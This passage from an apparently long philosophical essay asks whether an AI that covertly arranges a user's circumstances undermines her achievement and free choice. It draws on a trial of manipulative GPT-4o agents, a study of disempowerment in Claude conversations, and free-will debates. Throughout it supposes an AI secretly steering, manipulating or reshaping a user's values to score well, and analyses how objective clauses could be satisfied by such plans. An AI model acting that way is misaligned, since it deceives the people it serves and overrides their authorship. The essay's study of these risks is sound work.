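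Some forces are weaker and easier to disrupt. Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, tested one in which the magician lays four cards face down in a row and asks the spectator to push one forward. The third card from the spectator's left is easy to reach, and 52% of participants chose it, compared with the 25% expected from an even spread. They were unaware that their behaviour was so predictable. But the force worked less well when the magician told them explicitly that they were making a decision. An AI could likewise tell Ana that the lease is a real decision and that she should take her time over it, but an AI that scores higher when she signs has an incentive to leave that out.

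Few people care which card they get, so people may notice steering more often in choices that matter to them than card tricks suggest. In ordinary life, the feeling of having done something is probably a fair guide to having done it, because usually nobody is arranging the cues that produce the feeling. If the AI's objective included Ana's feeling of authorship, the AI would have a reason to arrange them. It might mention a street to her the evening before the estate agent rings, so that she feels the idea was already hers.

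### Steering by conversation

The experiments so far steered people through rewards, timing and the position of cards. AI systems that people talk to can also use argument, flattery and selective information.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial with 233 people, reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025). Each participant read about a hypothetical person's problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a budget or coping with criticism at work. Participants rated four possible solutions, one good and three harmful, discussed the problem with an AI agent for at least ten turns, and then rated the solutions again.

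One group talked to a neutral agent instructed to help. A second group's agent had a hidden objective that gave it 100 points for moving the participant to one harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the good one. A third group's agent had the same objective plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

On the emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative agent, compared with 13% with the neutral one. On the purchases, they switched in about 60% of cases with the manipulative agents. For the neutral agent, the paper's abstract gives 36% and its results section 28%, but the gap is large either way. The manipulative agent that was told only what would score points persuaded people without a list of tactics, and having the list made no significant difference to how often people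 switched.

Most participants who talked to a manipulative agent found it helpful. The share ranged from 76% to 87%, depending on the agent and the type of problem, compared with 87% to 98% for the neutral agent. Suspicion was most common among people who discussed purchases with the agent that had the list of tactics, but only 29% of them mentioned signs of a hidden motive, although Sabour and colleagues did not ask about hidden motives directly.

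The participants had no money at stake and were answering on behalf of an imaginary person, so they may have changed their minds more easily than they would about their own lives. But the agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that current systems far surpass. The neutral agent also changed people's minds, sometimes for the better. In 32% of the purchase cases, people switched to the best option after talking to it, compared with about 5% for the manipulative agents. An AI that wanted Ana to choose the right shop could probably persuade her at least as easily as the manipulative agents persuaded people to choose badly.

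It is harder to find out what happens when people use AI in their own lives. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from about a week in December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, which they define as having inaccurate beliefs, making value judgments that are not authentically one's own, or acting in ways that don't fit one's values. Because a transcript seldom reveals someone's values, they mostly measured only the potential for disempowerment, such as a user handing over moral judgments to the AI.

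Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious potential to distort the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The classifiers found moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% about software development. Signs that disempowerment had actually occurred were rarer, appearing in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following the AI's advice may never come back to say so.

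In some of the action cases, users had sent an AI-written message to a partner or relative and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They knew they had lost the authorship of something they cared about, but they had usually asked the AI for the words. The figures are therefore better evidence of how readily people hand over their decisions than of how often an AI covertly steers them. Covert steering might not show up in the figures at all. If an AI arranged for Ana to hear about a vacant shop at the right moment, her conversations with it could look like ordinary coaching.

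Sharma and colleagues also found that, in a separate set of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This could matter for training, since developers use human feedback to shape how their models behave. But when the researchers selected responses using a model that Anthropic had trained to predict people's preferences, the rate of disempowering responses did not change much.

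The ratings also varied with whether users could tell that something had gone wrong. Conversations scored well below average when users showed, often by expressing regret, that they had acted against their own values, but above average when users had visibly adopted false beliefs. An AI that learned from these ratings would be penalized for the messages people regretted sending, but not for the false beliefs they still held.

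## Is a success an achievement if someone else ensured it?

Suppose the steering works. Ana takes the shop the AI steered her toward, works fourteen-hour days, and three years later the restaurant is busy. The AI had estimated a 95% chance of this before she signed the lease. Is the restaurant's success her achievement?

### Effort, skill and credit

Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarizes the theory from her book *Achievement* (2015), which defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in some product. The product can be worthless in itself, like being on top of Mount Everest. But someone who gets there by helicopter has hardly achieved anything, because the trip was easy. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying a pair of shoes can be an achievement for someone with one arm. The competence requirement excludes people who reach a goal while badly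 confused about what they are doing. Success doesn't have to have been likely, and Bradford counts both the development of penicillin, which took a good deal of luck, and a win against a large field of very skilled runners as achievements.

*Succeeding Competently* (von Kriegstein, 2019) defines competence as roughly the share a person knows of all the facts about how an activity produces its result, with more weight on beliefs that cover more of the causal chain. Ana knows why her dishes sell and why her staff stay, but not why she heard about the shop that week. If the restaurant's survival depended on ten equally weighty facts and she missed only that one, her competence would be 0.9. She also works as hard as any other owner, so on this theory her arranged success easily qualifies as an achievement.

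Ernest Sosa asks instead whether a success manifests the person's skill. Kelp (2013), in *Knowledge*, illustrates the idea with archers. An archer's skill has three parts: lasting abilities, the right condition on the day (such as being awake and sober), and a suitable situation (enough light and normal winds). A hit manifests skill only if all three are in place. If a strong wind blows a good shot off course and a helper with a wind machine blows it back, the hit doesn't manifest the archer's skill.

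John Greco holds that a success belongs to someone when their ability is the part of the causal explanation that stands out most. On this view, as Carter puts it in *Stratified Virtue Epistemology*, the success is not the person's own achievement if a special helper stands out more.

What stands out depends partly on what is normal, so Ana's credit would depend on how common such AI systems are. If she were the only restaurateur in town with an AI that could forecast three years of her decisions, people would explain her success by the AI. If every restaurateur had one, people would praise her cooking and not mention the AI, just as they don't mention the electricity. Von Kriegstein objects to this kind of dependence because, if achievements are valuable for their own sake, whether an event has that value can't change from one conversation to another.

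All three theories reject the policy in which the AI runs the restaurant, because Ana does nothing. Sosa's and Greco's also reject the paid actors, because her cooking isn't why the room is full. The arranged success is harder to judge. Sosa and Greco developed their theories to explain knowledge, which they treat as the achievement of reaching the truth through ability, and the most useful case of a hidden helper is about a thermometer.

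### The room that follows the thermometer

*Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (Pritchard, 2012) describes a man called Temp, who checks the temperature of his room with a thermometer. The thermometer is broken and fluctuates at random, but whenever Temp looks at it, a hidden helper uses the thermostat to make the room match the reading. Temp is right every time, but intuitively he doesn't know the temperature.

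Pritchard calls a true belief safe if it could not easily have been false. The helper makes Temp's beliefs very safe, so the problem is their "direction of fit" rather than luck. When someone reads a working thermometer, the belief depends on the room's temperature, so heating the room changes the belief. In Temp's case, the helper changes the temperature to match the belief. A condition that requires only that beliefs match the facts, in this situation and in similar ones, can't distinguish the two cases, because both meet it.

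This is a problem for a designer who hopes to protect Ana's authorship by requiring that her success not be a fluke. The more thoroughly the AI secures her restaurant, the less easily the restaurant could have failed, and the better her success meets that requirement.

When the AI coaches Ana, she learns what people on her street like to eat and changes her menu to suit them. When it hands out vouchers or buys up the rival café, it changes the market to suit whatever she has decided. If she had opened a herring bar, the AI would have found a way to fill that with customers too.

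The forecast policy is subtler because the AI picks among the streets without changing any of them. Similarly, Temp's helper could have a hundred rooms at different temperatures and lead Temp to whichever one agreed with the thermometer. The match would still be the helper's work, even though nobody touched a thermostat.

Even so, Ana's position differs slightly from Temp's, because his thermometer's readings are random and her decisions come from taste and training. Those decisions would have kept a restaurant going without any help in twenty of the hundred combinations of street and year. The AI could find her a place that suited her decisions only because they were good enough to work somewhere.

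### How much did Temp contribute?

On Pritchard's own theory, people know something when their true belief is safe and their abilities deserve a significant part of the credit for it. He keeps the second requirement weak so that it includes people like Jenny, who gets off a train in an unfamiliar city and asks the first person she meets for directions. The local who answers deserves most of the credit for her true belief. But Jenny would not have asked an obvious tourist or believed absurd directions, so her abilities deserve enough of the credit for her to know the way. Temp doesn't know the temperature, according to Pritchard, because his abilities have nothing to do with his being right.

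Kelp denies this. Temp chose to consult a thermometer rather than a lamp-post, and he would have dismissed a reading of minus twenty. Jenny did about as much, so the theory has to credit both with knowledge or neither. In Kelp's version of the story, the helper adjusts the thermometer to match the room, which restores the normal direction of fit. The argument works for either version because it compares only how much Temp and Jenny contribute.

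Hudson, in *Saving Pritchard's anti-luck virtue epistemology*, agrees that the theory should credit Temp with knowledge, and suggests that Pritchard could avoid this by adding a "true description" requirement, which Hudson admits is controversial. Broncano-Berrocal (2014), in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology*, argues that the ability requirement fails to guarantee the right direction of fit, which was the purpose Pritchard gave it.

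If they are right, requiring a significant contribution from Ana would achieve very little. She contributes far more than Temp or Jenny under the forecast policy. She arguably contributes enough even with the actors, because she cooks and serves every night and the actors would have nowhere to eat if she stopped.

Kelp thinks Sosa's idea of manifesting a skill does better. Reading thermometers is a skill for situations where the thermometer works. Temp's thermometer doesn't work, so his being right doesn't manifest the skill.

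Milburn (2015), in *Against Mixed Epistemology*, replies that Temp also has a reliable disposition to be right in rooms with a helper like his. Anyone who wants to exclude him must explain why this disposition is not one of his abilities. The same problem arises for Ana, who is only 20% likely to succeed at running a restaurant in a place picked at random, but 95% likely to succeed in a place an AI has picked for her. To require that her success manifest her skill, designers would first have to decide which of these success rates measures her skill.

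### Piano teachers and game designers

Good teachers do much of their work by arranging circumstances so that people succeed. A piano teacher chooses a piece that a pupil can just manage and may be 95% sure that the concert will go well. When it does, the success is still the pupil's achievement, because the pupil learned and performed the piece. If the teacher's confidence made it less of an achievement, pupils with worse teachers would deserve more credit for succeeding.

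Games are even more thoroughly arranged. Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers could carry the ball to the hole, but they accept rules that forbid it because they want to play golf. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), argues that game designers shape players' goals and abilities as well as their obstacles. A designer may fit the obstacles to the abilities so carefully that almost everyone who perseveres will finish, but the people who finish have still solved the puzzles.

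Chance also arranges people's circumstances, and philosophers often count the resulting successes as achievements. Pritchard (2010), in *Achievements, Luck and Value*, imagines an archer who picks one of several targets and skilfully hits it. Unknown to the archer, each of the other targets has a forcefield that would have repelled the arrow. Pritchard calls this environmental luck. If instead one freak gust blew the arrow off course and another blew it back, luck would come between the archer's skill and the hit. In the forcefield case, the archer was lucky to be in a position to achieve something, but the shot is no less of an achievement.

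Suppose a friend who knows about the forcefields suggests the clear target. The archer draws the same bow and the arrow follows the same path. It would be odd if the shot counted as an achievement when chance picked the target but not when a friend did. Likewise, eighty of Ana's hundred possible openings have forcefields, and the AI guides her to one of the other twenty.

Carter's *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* disputes the premise in the case of knowledge, arguing that the kind of environmental luck that rules out knowledge also rules out cognitive achievement. Extending that view to restaurants would be harsh, because it would deny credit to every owner who happened to open on one of the few streets where they could do well, even if no one had helped them.

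The archer analogy has a weakness, however. Choosing a street is part of running a restaurant, but archery contests test shooting and don't usually test the choice of target.

### What could separate a coach from a rigger?

Whether a success is an achievement seems to depend more on why failure was unlikely than on how unlikely it was. Pritchard counts an easy putt by Tiger Woods as an achievement, because Woods's great skill makes it easy. A swimming instructor who walks beside the pool with a pole makes sure that the pupil won't sink, but if the instructor never uses the pole, the pupil still swam the length. A chance of failure doesn't seem to be enough, either. Ana keeps a 5% chance of failure under the forecast policy, and the AI could easily leave her a little more if the objective required it.

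Whether the person was told about the help may also matter. Von Kriegstein describes Felix, who wants to be a millionaire by the age of 24 and starts an online dating site. The site is doing well when, on his 22nd birthday, the army stages a coup and shuts down the internet for half a year. The generals have planned this for years, and they have also planned to compensate successful online merchants generously. The payment makes Felix a millionaire. His work made this outcome likely from the start, though by a route he knew nothing about.

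If Felix had foreseen both the coup and the compensation, von Kriegstein would have no qualms about calling his success an achievement. The trouble is that he didn't, and that news of the coup alone should have made him change his plans. Von Kriegstein therefore proposes a test with two parts. The person's actions must make success likely, and the person must justifiably believe this, with no unforeseen event that would have undermined the belief had they known about it. The test makes an exception for events that something else cancels out. (As worded, the exception seems to let Felix back in, because the compensation cancels out the coup.)

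Ana passes this test. It catches hidden facts that would have discouraged her, but if she had learned that an AI had picked the shop because she would thrive there, she would have had more reason to think her plan was a good one.

Telling Ana could still make a difference, because she could then treat the AI as she would a property consultant, and knowing whose advice to take is a business skill. But a boxer whose opponent has agreed to lose doesn't achieve more by knowing about it. And a pupil's solution usually counts even if the teacher never explained why one exercise came before another.

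A more promising difference is whether the result still depends on the person's skill. Two shops might each give Ana a 95% chance of success. One is opposite a hospital whose night staff have nowhere else to eat, so almost any restaurant would survive there. The other is among fussy diners who would love her food but desert a worse cook. Her cooking keeps the restaurant open only in the second shop. This distinction also fits the benign cases, because a pupil who doesn't practise will play badly however well the teacher chose the piece.

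Dependence on skill is not quite enough, though. Kelp mentions a helper who uses the wind machine only for competently fired shots, so the hits depend on the archer's skill. Pritchard's standard could give the archer significant credit, whereas on Sosa's view the hits don't manifest skill because the winds aren't normal. Ana's AI could likewise send out vouchers only in weeks when the food was excellent, so that her skill triggered the vouchers that filled the room. A better requirement is that her skill produce the success in the usual way, with people coming back because they liked their dinner. Formal tests of skill try to make such requirements precise.

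The last candidate is whether the helper fixes the arrangement in advance or keeps adjusting it to secure the result. Some racing games slow down the computer's cars when the player falls behind, and a player who notices may well feel that the win was worth less. But good teachers also adjust all the time, for instance by giving a struggling pupil easier exercises. This is still teaching because the standard for passing stays the same. A teacher who lowers the pass mark until everybody passes changes that standard, and so gives certificates to pupils who haven't earned them.

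A ban on adjustment would stop the AI from sending in diners whenever bookings fell, but it wouldn't affect the forecast policy, in which the AI does all its work before Ana signs. If the forecast is accurate enough, an arrangement fixed in advance can achieve most of what later adjustments would.

The game designer also fixes the arrangement in advance, but makes one level for everybody without knowing who will play it, and some players never finish. Ana's AI chooses a level for one player after working out how she will play.

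### What Ana can claim

Boxing managers sometimes match a young fighter with opponents he is likely to beat. He still has to beat them, which takes skill and courage. But people who follow boxing discount his record, because it is weak evidence of how he would do against anyone else.

Ana's restaurant is a similar case. She has run a good restaurant on that street for three years. But someone else found the street for her, and finding a good street is a large part of the trade. She hasn't shown that she could succeed without that help. Pritchard makes a similar distinction about a runner who comes second, and so hasn't achieved a win, but may have achieved a personal best. If Ana believes that she beat odds of four to one against her, she overestimates her achievement, but she is right that she has one.

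Designers might therefore try to score how great an achievement is, so that the AI aims for more than the smallest one that qualifies. Von Kriegstein favours treating competence as a matter of degree, so that a success scores higher the more likely the person's actions made it. Difficulty is a separate measure of an achievement's value. The forecast policy scores very well on competence because it puts Ana where her actions are likely to succeed. If the objective also gave enough weight to difficulty, the AI would look for the hardest street where it was still confident she would succeed. That is closer to what a good coach does, but the AI would still be choosing her challenges based on its forecast that she will succeed.

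Ana could also set the standard herself. Von Kriegstein points out that people's goals are usually more precise than their descriptions of them. A mountaineer, for example, wants to reach the summit in a certain way, not just to be on top. Someone could ask Ana beforehand whether a restaurant in a place that an AI had secretly picked would count as what she wanted. If she said no, the forecast policy would fail by her own standard, whether or not her success was an achievement. The AI would then have to leave her wishes as they are.

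A demanding achievement condition could require that Ana's skill keep the restaurant open in the usual way. This would exclude the takeover, the actors, the vouchers and the shop opposite the hospital, but not the shop among the fussy diners. Her skill keeps that restaurant open, just as it would have if she had found the shop by chance. A condition strict enough to exclude that case would probably also exclude the pupil's concert.

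## Does a hidden planner make a choice less free?

Ana's cooking keeps the restaurant open at the shop among the fussy diners, so her success is hard to fault as an achievement. How she came to sign the lease may still trouble people. She looked round the shop, liked it and decided to take it, and the AI had predicted that she would. Philosophers of free will have argued for decades about whether a planner like this makes a person less free, usually using much stranger cases.

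The argument starts from determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Compatibilists hold that people could act freely even if determinism were true, because freedom depends on things like whether a person can weigh reasons and act on them. Incompatibilists hold that if determinism is true, nobody acts freely. Libertarians are incompatibilists who believe that people do sometimes act freely, and so conclude that determinism is false.

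The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* warns that many writers now use these labels for views about moral responsibility instead of free will. One can exist without the other. Also, most of the famous cases are about whether to blame a killer, whereas Ana's case is about credit.

### A goddess with a thirty-year plan

Alfred Mele published the zygote argument in 2006, and Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, quotes it at length. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She knows the exact state of her deterministic universe and its laws, so she can deduce what any zygote (a fertilized egg) will grow into. She puts one together, atom by atom, inside a woman called Mary. It grows into Ernie, who thirty years later thinks the matter over, judges that it would be best to do a certain act, A, and does it. That brings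 about Diana's event. Mele stipulates that Ernie is mentally healthy, well informed and exceptionally self-controlled, and that nobody has coerced him. The argument then runs:

1. Because of the way Diana made his zygote, Ernie is not a free agent and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility go, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal zygote does in a deterministic universe.
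3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

Mele is agnostic about the conclusion because he is agnostic about the first premise.

Diana closely resembles an optimizer whose objective is "Ernie freely does A", with "freely" defined by a compatibilist's list of conditions. Her policies are the zygotes she could build. Because she can predict perfectly, each zygote gives her objective a probability of either 0 or 1, and she builds one that gives it 1. Ana's AI chooses among streets and years in the same way, but the highest probability it can reach is 0.95. Diana also creates Ernie's character, while the forecast policy works with the character Ana already has.

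Fischer, a compatibilist, thinks the first premise is appealing because of the order in which the cases are presented. Suppose Ernie's parents, John and Mary, conceive him by accident when their contraception fails. If Ernie grows up to deliberate well and do A, a compatibilist will call the act free. How he was conceived seems irrelevant, and it still seems irrelevant if the couple wanted a baby, wanted a particular kind of baby, or even chose the moment of conception to have a son who would do A. Fischer then puts Diana in the couple's place and sees no reason to change the verdict. People who start with Diana tend to conclude that the ordinary Ernie is unfree too. Fischer calls this a stalemate, because the argument includes no reason to start with one case rather than the other.

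The couple are an imperfect substitute for Diana because, although they intend A, Fischer doesn't give them the power to compare thousands of possible children and pick the one who will do it. If Diana had wanted a different act, she would have built a different Ernie. Even so, the first premise is less obvious than it looks. In *It was all a cruel angel’s thesis from the start*, Cova also concludes from experiments that ordinary people's intuitions about zygote cases do not support the argument.

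### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom's four-case argument moves in small steps from a planner to ordinary causes. In each case, Professor Plum decides to kill White for selfish reasons and meets the usual compatibilist conditions. In Case 1, neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to reason, which makes his thinking selfish enough to guarantee the decision. In Case 2, they programmed him at the beginning of his life. In Case 3, the community that raised him trained him to be selfish. Case 4 is an ordinary deterministic world with no planner.

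Cohen sets out the reasoning in *The Manipulation Argument, At the Very Least, Undermines Classical Compatibilism*. Plum is not to blame in Case 1, and no two cases differ in a way that affects his responsibility. So he is not to blame in Case 4 either, and compatibilism is false. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determine what he decides.

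Critics of an earlier Case 1, in which the neuroscientists controlled Plum from moment to moment, replied that such a puppet isn't really acting. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom therefore makes the interference brief and small. He compares it to hearing bad news, which can make people behave worse without making their behaviour any less their own. The neuroscientists calculate that 15 units of selfishness will be just enough for Plum to kill White, and they induce exactly that much. If Plum had recently had a pay rise, it would have taken 16 units, so with 15 he would have let White live. Plum's reasoning still responds to his situation.

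Eddy Nahmias suggested that people excuse Plum because they assume the neuroscientists would have raised the dose if needed. Pereboom responded by stipulating that the equipment can't go above 15.

Ana's AI makes a similar calculation without touching her brain. It works out which circumstances will lead her ordinary reasoning to the right shop, and arranges them. Some replies to Pereboom therefore don't apply to her. For example, *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) answers only Case 1, by arguing that direct manipulation stops Plum from acting intentionally at all, but Ana clearly does act intentionally.

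### The hard line

Some compatibilists accept that Ernie and Plum are free and responsible, or at least deny that anyone has shown otherwise. The best-known defence of this "hard line" is *A Hard-line Reply to Pereboom's Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (McKenna 2008). According to *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr 2024), McKenna reverses Pereboom's argument. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in Case 4, so they should be undecided. Since Pereboom himself says that the cases don't differ in any way that matters, that person should also be undecided about Case 1.

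This doesn't prove that a manipulated person is free. To support that claim, McKenna points to real people who change radically without foreseeing or controlling the change, as some new parents and religious converts report. Few would say that a new father's devotion to his child isn't really his.

Harry Frankfurt took the most uncompromising position, that how freely people act does not depend on where the conditions that led to their choice came from. On that view, Ana is as free when the AI tells her about the shop as she would be if the wind had blown the advertisement through her door.

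### How she came to want it

Frankfurt's view becomes harder to accept when the planner changes what a person values. In another of Mele's cases, Sally goes to bed as one of the kindest people alive. Overnight, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, a killer who long ago worked hard to rid himself of any reluctance to be cruel. Sally wakes with a surprising desire to kill her neighbour, finds that it fits everything she now cares about, and kills him. De Marco and Cyr expect many people to hold Chuck responsible but not Sally, although the two now have much the same values and abilities. In Mele's reverse case, Chuck wakes with Sally's values and spends the day on charitable deeds, and many people will feel that he deserves no credit for them.

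Historical theories explain these verdicts by holding that a person's present freedom depends partly on how they came to be as they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) lists John Christman, Mele, and Fischer and Mark Ravizza among their defenders. Christman asks whether the person resisted the process that gave them a desire, or would have resisted it if they had paid attention to it. Mele focuses on values acquired in ways that bypass a person's capacity to assess and revise them. Fischer and Ravizza require the person to act from a reasons-responsive mechanism of their own, roughly a way of making decisions that takes account of reasons and for which the person has taken responsibility.

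Cohen distinguishes negative conditions, which require only that a person's past lack a certain kind of defect, from positive ones, which require that it contain something. Designers could add a negative condition to the two-state automaton by having it switch to "spoiled" if the AI plants a value in Ana behind her back, provided the history records such acts. If the condition is positive, however, the AI can supply whatever the past has to contain. Pereboom likewise objects to Fischer and Ravizza that manipulators could cause someone to meet their ownership condition, and they admit this. Fischer still favours a positive condition in *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021).

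A negative condition would also need a threshold. Mele imagines Carl, who has sworn off snacks. About once a day, a manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him an urge to snack that he can resist, and Carl gives in about 5% of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for those snacks depends on whether the urge came from the messages or arose normally.

Ernie satisfies even a well-drawn historical condition, because Diana finishes her work before he has a mind to bypass, and his values then develop like anyone else's. A historical condition would stop the AI from making Ana content with a Saturday counter. But the forecast policy similarly passes, because she uses her own taste and all her critical powers when she judges the vacant shop.

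### The soft line

A compatibilist can also agree that Ernie is not fully free but reject the second premise, arguing that Diana's planning makes him different from people shaped by ordinary causes. This is one form of the "soft line". *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) tests several attempts to identify this difference.

Gideon Yaffe answers that a manipulator, unlike natural causes, tracks the result. If the victim starts to depart from the plan, the manipulator steps in to correct this, so the victim has fewer possible lives. But Ernie would seem no freer if Diana died the moment she finished the zygote. De Marco and Cyr suggest that a planner with enough foresight tracks the result in advance, by choosing a plan that already allows for anything that might go wrong. Ana's AI could likewise switch itself off on the day she signs the lease.

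Robyn Repko Waller proposes that a person deserves less praise or blame for an act if another agent effectively intended the act and intervened to bring it about, and the person did not deliberately cause that agent's intention. Diana fits this description, but so does a friend who suggests a chocolate bar to someone who has been cranky. De Marco and Cyr object that Waller's test can't explain why Ernie seems so much less responsible than the person who eats the chocolate. The problem is worse for the designers of Ana's AI, because an AI that teaches her bookkeeping so that she will succeed fits the description as well as one that picks her street.

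Oisín Deery and Nahmias look for the causal source of an act, meaning the earlier factor that most dependably predicts it even when circumstances change. Suppose that just after Ernie decides to do A, his sister texts that she has landed on Mars, and he is so proud that he forgets about A. Ernie could not have allowed for the text when he decided, but Diana would have foreseen it and built a different zygote to make sure that A still happened. So Diana's decision, not Ernie's, is the source of his act. This test seems better at distinguishing coaching from forecasting. What Ana does with a bookkeeping lesson is largely up to her, whereas an AI that knows the hundred combinations could make her succeed or fail by choosing which shop she hears about.

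De Marco and Cyr answer with the case of a novice brain surgeon who turns a kind woman into a killer by luck, then fails badly when he tries the same operation on other people. Her decision now predicts the killing better than his does, so she counts as its source, yet she seems no more responsible than Sally. They also describe Natalie, whose values change overnight in the same way because of a freak electromagnetic storm. Nobody planned that change, so a theory about planners doesn't apply to it.

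These counterexamples are a bigger problem for a theory of responsibility than for an objective. The surgeon and the storm show that people can lose their freedom without a competent planner. Ana's designers can accept a clause that misses such cases, because flukes don't give an optimizer a high expected score and the clause can still rule out the reliable plans. The friend with the chocolate bar is a more serious problem for them, because the AI can't coach if their clause treats friendly advice as interference.

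### Being subject to another's will

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), described an autonomous person as part author of their own life. That takes certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Philopedia's *The Morality of Freedom* explains independence as freedom from coercion and manipulation. Coercion takes options away, while manipulation can leave every option in place and still reduce autonomy, because it interferes with how the person decides and subjects their will to someone else's. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* calls this account deeply relational. Counting the shops still open to Ana therefore wouldn't show whether she was independent. It is less clear that the forecast policy counts as manipulation in Raz's sense, since her reasoning works as well as it ever did.

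In *Freedom and Indoctrination*, Garnett develops a similar idea in more detail. On this account, getting someone to do something doesn't subject them to a foreign will if they could understand the plan, including the means, and wouldn't repudiate it if they knew about it. A smoker who hires a hypnotist meets this condition, but someone who falls for a hidden sales technique usually doesn't.

When a case fails the test, Garnett measures the subjection by how strongly the person would reject the plan, how much the plan raised the probability of the act, and how specific the intended act was. For example, getting someone to stay in a room subjects them more than getting them to stay in a country.

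This explains what is wrong in Ernie's case without appealing to determinism. An ordinary indoctrinator has to close a pupil's mind because they can't foresee where an open one will go. Diana can leave Ernie's mind open because she knows where it will go, and Garnett concludes that Ernie is as subject to a foreign will as any indoctrinated pupil. If Diana could predict him only with high probability, he would be somewhat less subject to her will, but still subject to it. Ana's open-mindedness does not protect her from a good forecaster either.

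Garnett develops the account for influence on what people want, and notes that most offers, which change people's options rather than their wants, are harmless. A vacant shop is more like an offer, but the same test is easy to apply. The forecast policy raises Ana's chance of success far more than coaching does. It leaves the menu and the staff to her, but it depends on a particular shop in a particular week, while coaching prescribes much less. The largest difference is probably that few people would object to learning that someone had taught them bookkeeping hoping they would do well.

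Garnett thinks Ernie could deserve blame for A and still lack a freedom worth having. Similarly, Ana could deserve all the praise she gets for her restaurant and still be less independent than she believes.

### Mackie's question and Plantinga's answer

Theologians faced this problem long before anyone thought of Diana. Mackie (1955), in *Evil and Omnipotence*, argued that because evil exists, there cannot be a God who is both all-powerful and wholly good. Many believers reply that evil comes from human free will. *Mackie on the problem of evil* points out that this reply needs two claims: that free will is worth the evil, and that even God could not create free beings and ensure that they never do wrong. Mackie challenged the second. People sometimes freely choose well, and he argued that if doing so once involves no contradiction, neither does doing so every time. He therefore asked why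 God did not plan as Diana does, but with better aims, and make only people who would always freely choose well.

*Transworld Depravity and Unobtainable Worlds* (Otte, 2009) sets out the distinction on which Alvin Plantinga's answer depends. God strongly actualizes a state of affairs by causing it directly. God weakly actualizes a state of affairs by causing something else, to which people would respond by freely bringing that state of affairs about. Plantinga was a libertarian about freedom, so he held that God can't cause a free choice. God can only put people in situations where they would choose well, and it isn't up to God which situations those are.

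Perhaps, then, some people would go wrong at least once whatever God did. Plantinga called this transworld depravity. If every person God could create were like that, God could not create a world with moral good and no moral evil. Plantinga claimed only that this is possible, which is enough to answer a charge of contradiction.

Otte found a flaw in the original definition, which let T include everything God causes, even after the choice. For example, in one possible world, Adam's only free choice is whether to kill himself. He chooses not to, and God then announces that he chose well and makes him ruler of Eden. If God causes the announcement and the appointment, Adam must have chosen well. So it isn't true that he would have gone wrong whatever God did, and the same argument shows that it is impossible for everyone to be depraved in this sense. Otte repairs the definition by limiting T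 to what happens up to the choice and excluding anything that depends on how the choice turns out.

Ana's AI needs the same restriction. T can include the vacant shop, the week she hears of it and the bank's approval of her loan, but not the good reviews she will earn later. The AI strongly actualizes T, and Ana freely signs, hires and cooks. Because the AI has forecast what she would do in each of the hundred combinations, it can choose a T from which her free choices lead to success, and so, in Plantinga's terms, it weakly actualizes her restaurant.

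Robert Adams and others have doubted that there is any fact about what a person would freely do in a situation that never arises. The AI doesn't need such facts, because a probability of 0.95 is enough to make the plan worth choosing. It would have no workable plan only for someone who would fail in all hundred combinations, a condition analogous to transworld depravity. Ana would succeed in twenty. The more circumstances an AI can arrange, the more people it can place where they would succeed.

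### What each view adds to the authorship condition

Incompatibilism alone does not distinguish coaching from forecasting. If determinism is true, Ana is unfree under every policy, so an objective that requires a free choice scores every policy at zero. If determinism is false, her choices may be free in the libertarian's sense, but the AI can still arrange things so that she will probably make the right ones. Requiring her choices to be undetermined therefore does not protect her from this kind of planning.

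The other views do make a difference, as the table below shows. It keeps the earlier clauses about business decisions and customers, and adds a policy in which the AI secretly reshapes Ana's tastes until she makes every decision the way the AI would. In this example, somebody else assigned the AI to Ana, and she would welcome coaching but reject the last two policies if she knew about them. Each clause is either met or not, although Waller and Garnett both allow for degrees. As before, the figures are illustrative and bold marks the policy the optimizer would pick.

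| Policy | No further clause (hard line) | Nobody planted her values (historical) | Nobody intended her success and intervened to produce it (Waller) | She would not reject the plan if she knew of it (Garnett) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Ana alone | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.20** | 0.20 |
| Coach her | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | **0.45** |
| Forecast her decisions and pick the street and year | 0.95 | **0.95** | 0 | 0 |
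| Reshape her tastes | **0.97** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Arranged success passes under the hard line, but anyone who takes that line in every case must accept the reshaped tastes too. De Marco and Cyr point out that many philosophers are hard-liners about Ernie but not about Sally. Those philosophers would add the historical clause, and the optimizer would go back to forecasting.

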